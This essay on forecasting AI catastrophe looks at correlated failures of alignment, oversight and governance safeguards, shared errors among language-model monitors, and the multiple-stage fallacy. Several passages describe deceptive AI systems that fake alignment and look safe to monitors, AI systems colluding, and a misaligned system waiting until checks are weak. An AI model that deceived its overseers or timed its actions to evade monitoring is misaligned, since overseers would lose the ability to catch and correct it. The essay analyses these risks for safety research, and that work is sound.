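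A shared draw would have captured the correlations that Carlsmith's separate random draws missed. It can also overcorrect, because using one draw for a whole group treats estimates that share some evidence as if they shared all of it. The correction should shrink as forecasters get separate evidence about each layer.

No correction would be needed if the optimist and the pessimist disagreed only about alignment. If both gave each of the other three layers a 50% chance of failing, averaging their estimates before multiplying would give the right answer, 6.25%. The correction can also lower the estimate instead of raising it. Someone might think that if alignment is hard, the danger will be obvious and governments will act. Suppose that in one of two equally likely cases, alignment has a 90% chance of failing and governance has a 10% chance, and in the other these chances are swapped. The chance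 that both fail is 9% in either case, but multiplying the averages gives 25%.

### Correcting twice

A forecaster who multiplies true conditional probabilities does not need to correct again for shared causes. In the hidden-state example, shared causes raised the joint probability from 6% to 15.45%, a factor of about 2.6. The conditional probabilities of 0.4, 0.4875 and 0.792 already include that increase. Multiplying by 2.6 again would give almost 40%, well above the 30% maximum.

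The same applies to Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist, whose four 50% figures are already conditional, so 6.25% can stand as it is.

A forecaster torn between the strong optimist and the pessimist should raise the estimate after each failure. The first layer has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, the pessimist is probably right, and the second layer's chance of failing rises to 82%. The chances for the third and fourth are 89% and 90%, so the chance that all four fail is 32.8%. If this forecaster writes 50% four times, those are marginal probabilities, even if they are labelled conditional. True conditional probabilities can account for shared evidence as well as shared causes, but only if the forecaster asks at each step how the earlier failures would affect the next layer and what they would reveal about the forecaster's own estimates.

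It is often hard to tell whether a forecaster has already allowed for shared errors, and it isn't clear from Carlsmith's report whether he did. Raising each of his probabilities by about ten points gave an overall probability of nearly 13%, and lowering them gave 1.6%. If his numbers are best guesses that could all be wrong in the same direction, and those two cases are equally likely, the average is about 7%, compared with his 5%. If he had already allowed for such errors when choosing the later numbers, the 5% needs no change.

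A group can bring the problem back by averaging its members' numbers branch by branch instead of averaging their totals, even when every member has given true conditional probabilities.

A forecaster can use two corrections together if they cover different things. They might use hard and easy worlds for the causes they can name and a beta factor for the rest. The β should then be smaller than it would be on its own, because it covers only the failures that the two worlds don't explain.

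## Which AI safeguards are likely to fail together?

To correct for dependence, a forecaster needs a rough estimate of how often one safeguard fails when another has failed. Nobody can measure this directly, but researchers can reason about which conditions would defeat several safeguards at once and measure how often separately built computer systems make the same mistakes.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

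In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Florian Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the student will outperform the teacher.
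- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.

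They then asked whether each technique could fail under each of seven conditions, and answered by argument rather than experiment. For instance, they think a human judge might be unable to follow a debate between superintelligent systems, just as gorillas couldn't judge a debate between people.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique has more than a negligible chance of failing under that condition. A safety tax is what developers lose by using a technique, often some performance, and the technique fails if they won't accept that loss. Emergent misalignment happens when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Evaluation is hard when judging an answer isn't much easier than producing one. Bad generalization means that a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

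| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
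| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three techniques share five weaknesses, and the rows for AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are identical. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge amount of data, and all three need someone or something that can judge its answers. They are also the easiest to add to current training methods. Because of their shared weaknesses, a developer who uses all three gets less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

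Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Scientist AI is the only technique that avoids bad generalization, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a strong reason not to use it.

The paper's table and text are inconsistent about iterated amplification. The table does not list deception or collusion as weaknesses of this technique, but Dung and Mai write in the text that models working on different parts of a task might deceive people or collude with each other. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that avoid early deception, which also contradicts the table. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and is no longer one of the two techniques with the fewest.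 A smaller inconsistency concerns Scientist AI, for which capability gains are marked "unclear" in the table but they are listed as a weakness in the text.

Counting the weaknesses two techniques share doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. Two techniques might share five failure conditions that each have a 1% chance of occurring, so those conditions could defeat both at most 5% of the time. Another pair might share only bad generalization, but if that has a 30% chance of occurring, both could fail 30% of the time. Dung and Mai don't estimate these chances, and they call their analysis exploratory. They also leave out monitoring, safety testing and regulation, so the table covers only the alignment layer.

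### Programs that students wrote separately

Engineers were testing whether separate development leads to independent failures long before language models existed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

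The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests. The programs failed 0.07% of the time on average, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The same results also give a conditional probability. If one of the 18,962 recorded failures is chosen at random, the chance that a randomly chosen program from the other 26 failed the same test is about 1.8%, compared with about 0.05% if the failures had been independent. A backup program was therefore about 35 times as likely to fail when needed as the independence assumption implies, but it still worked 98% of the time. Knight and Leveson concluded only that backup programs may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

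About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and all 37 were among the 231. But four programs shared a different fault, in how they compared angles, and on only eight tests did it make more than one of them fail. Two safeguards can have the same flaw and still rarely fail at the same time, which is another reason not to read the table of alignment techniques as a table of correlations.

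Students from different universities still made the same mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

The experiment used one fairly small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and some supporters of multi-version programming criticized it. However, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) reports that other researchers' experiments confirmed the experiment's conclusion. Multi-version programming used to be too expensive for most projects, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes new interest in it now that language models can write programs cheaply.

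### Language models share more of their mistakes

Developers already use language models to check other language models, so errors that models share are a direct problem for oversight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the rate of agreement when both models were wrong was 87%.

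These percentages show that models have the same misconceptions, but not how often two models are wrong at the same time. How often they are wrong together matters more for a safeguard, because a dangerous system gets through if both monitors miss it, even for different reasons.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept a false claim. They tested 15 openly available models on five datasets, giving 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. They also tested probes, simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its answer. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the answers so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

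| | Models' answers | Internal probes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors (φ) | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Both accept a false claim | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The last two rows are the two terms of the earlier formula for φ. The probes made fewer joint errors because each probe was more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. When the better of two probes accepted a false claim, the other rejected it only about 40% of the time. Knight and Leveson's backup programs caught the other program's errors far more often, but they were also much more accurate individually.

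Choosing models from different families helped very little. It lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues explain that correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, so a modest drop in correlation reduces them by about one percentage point. A less accurate monitor from another family could easily cancel out that reduction.

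More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Similarity increased with capability, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern even between models from different companies with different designs. If this trend has continued, today's best models share more of their errors than the older models in these studies did.

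Some questions may be hard for every model, as some parts of the interceptor problem were for the students. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used disagreement among 100 people to measure difficulty. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the accuracy of a panel of models and the accuracy that independent models would have achieved. Difficulty could still be the cause, since a question that is easy for people could be hard for every model.

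### How much a panel of models adds

If models made independent errors and were about equally accurate, a majority vote should clearly beat the best of them. In these tests it mostly did worse:

| Test | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences, first dataset | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Logical relations between sentences, second dataset | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
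| Choosing the better explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The first three rows are from Kohli, whose nine models came from seven families. The last row is from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

Operators could stop a system whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, instead of taking a vote among the monitors. Then only the cases that every monitor misses are dangerous. On the law test, the best model was wrong on 9.5% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. So extra monitors can help a good deal even when a vote among them doesn't, as long as the operators can tolerate more false alarms.

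They still help much less than independent monitors would. On the first dataset in the table, all nine of Kohli's models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Each model was wrong about 32% of the time, so by the earlier formula for the effective number of layers, the nine are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli's formula, which measures how much a vote gains from the extra judges, uses the average φ of 0.39 and gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

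An estimate of how often models fail together can also be too low if it is based on correlations between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, less than half the actual rate. The copula was accurate for two models, but the error grew as Chen added more.

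An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly used the average φ, 0.53, in the copula instead of ρ, which was 0.78. This made the observed rate look 32 times as high as the predicted rate.

The format of a test also affects how often models fail together. Chen asked models the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. Every model got the same ten questions wrong without the options, but with them, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. One lucky guess is enough to prevent a joint failure, and guessing correctly is much easier with a short list of answers. The exact rates are uncertain because there were few joint failures, but a forecaster could clearly get very different estimates from two tests of the same knowledge.

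### Causes that reach all three layers

Two models that check each other's work both belong to the oversight layer. To estimate the chance that alignment, oversight and governance all fail, a forecaster also needs to consider causes that could affect all three. The most obvious candidates are competitive pressure, rapid capability gains and deception, each of which relates to a column in the table of alignment techniques.

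A company in a close race has less reason to adopt an alignment technique with a high safety tax, delay a release for more monitoring, or support rules that would slow it down. Governments may feel the same pressure if they think a rival country could get ahead. According to the table, the safety tax causes only Scientist AI and iterated amplification to fail, and its effect on debate is unclear. But the indirect effect may be worse, because competition pushes developers toward techniques with a low safety tax, which have most of their other weaknesses in common.

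Rapid capability gains can outpace every layer of safeguards at once. Weak-to-strong training relies on each generation of models to help align the next, so a sudden jump could leave the older models unable to give useful feedback. For the same reason, they could also fail to monitor the new model effectively. Legislators would have less time to understand the danger and pass laws.

Deception is a particularly strong common cause of failure because it hides the failure of one safeguard from the people responsible for the others. A deceptive system pretends to share its developers' goals, so it can go through alignment training without really changing and then look safe to the people monitoring it. Governments then don't get the evidence that might persuade them to act.

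The chance that all three layers fail depends on how alignment fails, as well as how often. Suppose alignment fails 40% of the time, as before, and half of those failures involve deception. If the system is deceptive, oversight and governance each fail 80% of the time. If it misbehaves openly, oversight fails 20% of the time and governance 30%. Assuming that oversight and governance fail independently within each case, the chance that all three fail is:

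0.4 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.14

That is more than twice the 6% we would get by treating the failures as independent, and over nine tenths of it comes from deceptive systems. These numbers are invented but consistent with overall failure rates of 0.3 for oversight and 0.5 for governance.

The three causes can also strengthen each other. Competition speeds up capability gains, and more capable systems may be better at deception. A forecaster who adds a separate correction for each cause could therefore count some of the same risk twice. No study has measured how much any of these causes makes the three layers fail together, so the case for them rests on arguments like the ones above.

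### When preventing an accident prevents a ban

In the deception example, governance did better when a system misbehaved openly, because people could see the danger. Visible misbehavior can therefore make oversight and governance less likely to fail together. Cappelen and colleagues, who proposed the four survival stories, describe a case in which preventing an accident also prevents the ban it would have prompted.

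Suppose an AI system is about to cause serious but limited damage, and its operators stop it in time. Nobody is hurt, the public hears little about it, and legislators move on. Developers keep building stronger systems until one is too capable for its operators to stop. If the first system had caused the damage, governments might have banned the later ones.

For example, suppose operators prevent the early accident 70% of the time. Governance later fails 20% of the time if the accident happened and 63% if it didn't, or about 50% of the time overall. If better monitoring raises the chance of preventing the accident to 90%, governance fails about 59% of the time overall. If alignment still fails 40% of the time and oversight of the later, stronger systems still fails 30% of the time, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6% to 7%.

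But better monitoring of early systems would probably teach people something about monitoring later ones. If those lessons lower the failure rate of later oversight from 30% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe is slightly below 6% again. A tree with only one branch for oversight can't show this tradeoff, because early success and late failure would have to share that branch.

The scenario also assumes that a prevented accident has little political effect. Carlsmith's warning shots include cases where people catch a system before it does much harm, and a well-publicized near miss might build support for regulation even if no one is hurt. The scenario is therefore most plausible when the near miss stays private and the accident would have been serious enough to lead to a ban.

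### From test errors to the probability of catastrophe

Measuring error correlations on tests can disprove independence, but it can't confirm independence for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, give the example of three programs that control a life-critical system by majority vote. Each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, even though the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than they thought.

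A catastrophe also differs from a test in ways that more testing wouldn't fix. Test questions stay the same whoever checks the answers, but a system with bad goals might wait to act until it expects every check to be weak. The checks would then fail together more often than they do on test questions. People might also respond to an early failure by strengthening the other checks, which would make joint failures less likely.

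The measurements are most useful for estimating how much a second AI monitor improves oversight. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1% of dangerous actions would get past both. Chen's average correlation (φ) was 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions and 0.53 on mathematics, and correlations in that range would raise the joint miss rate to between about 3% and 6%. The second monitor is still worth having, but a forecaster who multiplies the two miss rates will overestimate how much it helps.

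Using the same correlations for alignment and governance would be much harder to justify, because none of these studies covered laws or international agreements. Forecasters still have to use their own judgment to estimate how likely governance is to fail once the other layers have failed.

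## Does splitting a forecast into stages bias the answer?

Multiplying conditional probabilities could give an answer that is wrong in a predictable direction if people tend to make the same mistakes when they judge each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, thinks the answer usually comes out too low. In 2016 he described the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number.

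### Six stages to a nomination

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Silver listed six stages, from the early free-for-all through the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire to the endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of getting through each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

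By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing the remaining two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put the chance at 74%, and Trump later won the nomination.

Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of a mistake. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than most people thought at the start, and Silver didn't allow for that when he put each of the last two stages at 50%.

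But this mistake explains only part of the low total. Replacing the last two figures with the markets' single figure of 74% raises the original estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%. Silver later suggested that the starting estimate should have been 10–12%. Six equal stages would each need a probability of about 69% to give 11%, so on that view the numbers for the early stages were also too low.

Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, instead blames the lack of a real statistical model, agreeing with Silver's admission that he hadn't built one, and points out that the data had favored Trump for a long time. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* describes the six-stage theory as a wrong path that Silver's website had committed to. If that is right, paying attention to the polls would have helped more than better conditional probabilities.

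### Three separate errors

The multiple-stage fallacy is really three errors, and a forecaster can make any of them without the others.

One error is to multiply marginal probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. Yudkowsky adds that people who know the rule can still make this mistake, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their beliefs much less than seeing it happen. This error usually makes the final probability too low.

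Another error is avoiding probabilities close to 1. The markets' 74% implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Yudkowsky points out that those numbers would have sounded very overconfident without a market to support them. People who have read that experts are often overconfident may be especially reluctant to give such high numbers.

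The effect of this reluctance grows with the number of stages. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a forecaster splits it into equally likely stages but never gives any stage more than 90%:

| Number of stages | Correct probability for each stage | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 80% |
| 3 | 93% | 73% |
| 6 | 96% | 53% |
| 10 | 98% | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 12% |

A skeptic who wants a low total can therefore get one by adding stages, even if every individual number looks cautious.

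The remaining error is to treat an optional stage as a required one. Suppose a traveler has an 80% chance of catching the bus to the station and, once there, an 80% chance of catching the train. Multiplying gives a 64% chance of catching the train. But if the traveler could take a taxi after missing the bus, with a 90% chance of arriving in time, the chance of catching the train is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 0.8, or about 78%. Yudkowsky didn't think this error mattered much in Silver's forecast.

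### Soares's objection to Carlsmith

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% is mostly a product of this fallacy. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, their answer will tend toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for the six premises in Carlsmith's main argument and 12.5% for the three in the shorter version. The 5% estimate lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

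Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise versions both gave a total of about 5%. If a pull toward 50% had determined his numbers, the three-premise total should have been about eight times the six-premise one. The match is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith already knew the first answer when he chose numbers for the second.

Soares also tried both versions. Soares's probabilities for the shorter one were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares then correctly predicted that the six-premise version would give a lower total. Its probabilities were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. Part of the drop came from replacing one 95% step with two 95% steps. Soares believed that even 77% was too low, partly because further thought would push the conditional probabilities higher.

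Conditional probabilities are likely to be high because surprises early in a chain often have a common explanation. If the first two stages both happen as someone predicted, that person's reasons for predicting them probably apply to the later stages too. The forecaster undecided between the strong optimist and the pessimist accordingly raised the chance of failure from 50% for the first layer to 90% for the fourth.

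Soares sees one such connection between Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied in Soares's comments that he had been considering revising the fifth premise for this reason. Raising his probability for disempowerment from 40% to 70%, for example, would raise the total from 5% to 9%.

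### Is survival the event with many stages?

Carlsmith had tried to check for bias by restating his argument in terms of survival, which gave him a 95% chance that things would go well. Soares replied that this didn't address the objection, because any one of Carlsmith's conditions was enough for survival. Giving each of n such conditions a moderate probability pushes the chance of survival toward 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 87.5% for three conditions and about 98% for six, so the forecaster ends up optimistic with either framing.

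Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. To illustrate, Soares lists three conditions for humanity to survive to 2070:

- People have at least 20 years to prepare.
- The technical problem of alignment is fairly easy.
- AI researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it.

Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These numbers, which aren't Soares's own, show how moderate probabilities can also lead to a pessimistic answer.

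Carlsmith responded that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. For instance, humanity would still have some chance with less than 20 years to prepare. If there were a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the total chance of survival would rise to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 38%. The same error, treating optional stages as required, makes this forecast too pessimistic.

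Conditions for survival can also share causes. Soares has acknowledged that a world competent enough to meet one condition is more likely to meet the others, so multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of survival. He remains pessimistic because he doubts that the world is that competent.

### Defenses of staged forecasts

The chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong total must come from a wrong probability or from leaving out other routes to the outcome. Calling an estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show which number is wrong or which route is missing.

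Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require several things to happen. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Refusing to split this prediction into parts would hide how unlikely it is. A catastrophe from any one AI project may be a similar but less extreme case.

When premises share a cause, Carlsmith recommends the hidden-state method, which makes that cause a premise. For example, a forecaster could first estimate the chance that Trump is a very effective campaigner, then estimate his chance of nomination in each case. For AI, Carlsmith suggests variables such as how quickly AI becomes more capable and how competent society is in general. He sees less connection between how soon powerful AI arrives and how difficult alignment is.

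Carlsmith also thought that the three premises in his shorter version were close to the fewest the argument could use. He doubted that catastrophes not covered by his six premises made up anywhere near half of the risk.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman gave a more general defense of splitting forecasts into stages after Yudkowsky called one of his estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple stage fallacy. The estimate concerned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* points out that every probability in the estimate was conditional on nothing having gone wrong at the earlier stages. He left out alternative routes because he considered them much less likely than the main one. For example, he gave less than a 0.1% chance to repairing the frozen body directly instead of scanning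 the brain and simulating it on a computer.

Kaufman also denied being a motivated skeptic. Before building the model, he chose the probability of success that would persuade him to sign up for cryonics, and he wanted the answer to be high enough.

He did accept that imagining several earlier successes is hard. A comment on Yudkowsky's text shows why. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. A forecaster would have to allow for such explanations throughout a list of about 30 probabilities. Kaufman had made some of these adjustments. For instance, he thought the cost of running a simulated person was unlikely to be a problem in any future advanced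 enough to create one.

Kaufman's example of a successful staged estimate is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying for it. He says these estimates work much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can often measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next, which forecasters of AI catastrophe can't do.

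### The superforecasters' two answers

In 2022 and 2023, superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their final median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. The medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median estimate of the overall probability was 1%, about five times as high.

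This looks like a direct measurement of the bias, but medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people estimate a chain with two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Median** | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The two medians for the premises multiply to 4%, less than half the median overall estimate of 9%. The product can also be higher than the median overall estimate. If C gave 60% to both premises, both medians would be 60% and their product would be 36%, but the median overall estimate would still be 9%. The two methods always agree if the forecasters rank in the same order on every premise, because the same person is then in the middle throughout.

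The superforecasters also showed little reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Their median for disempowerment was only 5%, even assuming that misaligned AI had already done more than $1 trillion of damage. If 5% is too low, a more likely reason is that they didn't fully imagine how alarming such a world would be, or that they disagreed with Carlsmith about how well people would respond.

The superforecasters also answered two broader questions. Their median forecast was a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, would exist by 2070. They gave a median 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these medians gives 2.4%. This is higher than the 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but it covers another 130 years and doesn't require his six premises, so the difference isn't evidence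 of bias either.

A better test is to compare each person's product with the same person's direct overall estimate. The superforecasters' survey included a question on whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from a direct estimate, and in which direction.

The earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report can't provide such a test. Nine of them gave probabilities for all six premises, and eight of those nine gave an overall estimate within one percentage point of the product. Those eight probably got their overall estimates by multiplying, in which case the estimates aren't an independent check. The exception is Kokotajlo, who was already worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and may have raised the overall estimate to correct for it.

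### Evidence from psychology and forecasting

Experiments have found that people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven-draw bet, although it wins slightly less often, about 48% of the time (0.9⁷) compared with 50%.

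People also tended to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things would happen. These results suggest that someone who judges a whole chain at once could easily overestimate its probability, and that multiplying the chances of each stage would help. But the people in the experiment knew the chance for each draw, and the draws were independent. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to estimate the chance of each stage, and the stages are not independent.

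The way a question divides up the possibilities also affects the answer. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) describes experiments in which people gave an event a higher probability when the question "unpacked" it into separate cases. For example, people gave a higher total probability to death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes than to death from "natural causes" as a single category.

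Every premise in a chain like Carlsmith's is also a way for the catastrophe not to happen, so reading the list could raise people's estimates of the chance of survival. Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories could have the same effect. Soares's three conditions for survival do the opposite, because each one draws attention to a way for humanity to fail. Kaufman noticed a similar problem in the first version of the cryonics model, which had so many categories for "other" failures that together they had a 75% chance of preventing revival.

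Little research has tested whether splitting a forecast makes it more accurate. niplav (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, quotes a 2006 review that found only a few studies with proper control groups. Splitting helped in those studies, but they concerned forecasts of quantities over time. In one, people separately estimated a trend, a seasonal pattern and random variation, which isn't much like estimating a chain of conditional probabilities. According to the review, splitting can also make forecasts worse if the separate judgments are less familiar than the original one, or if making so many judgments tires people out.

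niplav then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, the model made one forecast directly and another by listing necessary conditions, estimating their conditional probabilities and multiplying. The direct forecasts had an average logarithmic score of −0.439 and the multiplied ones −0.206, where a score closer to zero is better. niplav had been 75% confident that direct forecasts would win.

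The test may have measured the effect of careful thinking more than the effect of multiplication. niplav told the model to give only a number for direct forecasts, but the multiplication method made it write out its reasoning. niplav thought it slightly more likely than not that asking the model to think step by step would work better still. Also, if most of the questions resolved to no, a method that made every probability too low could still have scored well. niplav still thought that multiplying pushes forecasts toward zero, but now believed that the benefit of clearer thinking outweighed this.

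### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The same argument started again over a newer estimate. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with modern methods would kill everyone. The blogger put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower humanity at 2.6%, using five stages. As in Cappelen and colleagues' model, any one protection is enough:

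| Protection | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that every protection so far has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

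The blogger Bentham's Bulldog anticipated being accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, and replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier protections failing. He added that people can also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true. He thought Trump's nomination was a different kind of case, because Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed the first few, whereas misaligned AI and a lack of warnings still wouldn't guarantee that everyone died.

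Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. Harms argued that a forecaster can label a probability as conditional without really imagining the earlier failures. Harms particularly objected to the blogger's suggestion of taking an "outside view" of each step, judging it by general experience rather than its details. To show the danger, Harms imagined a forecaster who splits the next hundred years into separate years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each. Together, these modest-sounding estimates imply a 63% chance that AI destroys humanity within the century.

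Harms says the five stages also leave out several routes to catastrophe. A single hostile system might threaten everyone with a terrible weapon even if most systems were aligned, or people might gradually lose power as they compete with AI. People could also use an obedient system to commit mass murder. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated the risk from misuse at 8%. If that 8% assumes misaligned AI hasn't already caused a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 10%.

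Harms and Bentham's Bulldog also seem to have understood the second stage differently. The original post referred to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Harms took this literally and doubted that developers would rely on RLHF to build superintelligence. A comment on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of Harms's essay, argues that Bentham's Bulldog used the term loosely to mean roughly the methods developers use now. Harms added a note accepting that, if so, much of the criticism of this stage might fail.

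Reluctance to give probabilities near 1 can't explain much of why the total is as low as 2.6%. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive and certain to be able to defeat humanity, the total would rise only to 3.6%. The result depends mainly on the three protections in the middle of the table. The two alignment stages together imply a 91% chance that alignment succeeds, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Anyone who accepts both 70% figures can check them by asking whether they would also have given 91% in answer to a single question about alignment.

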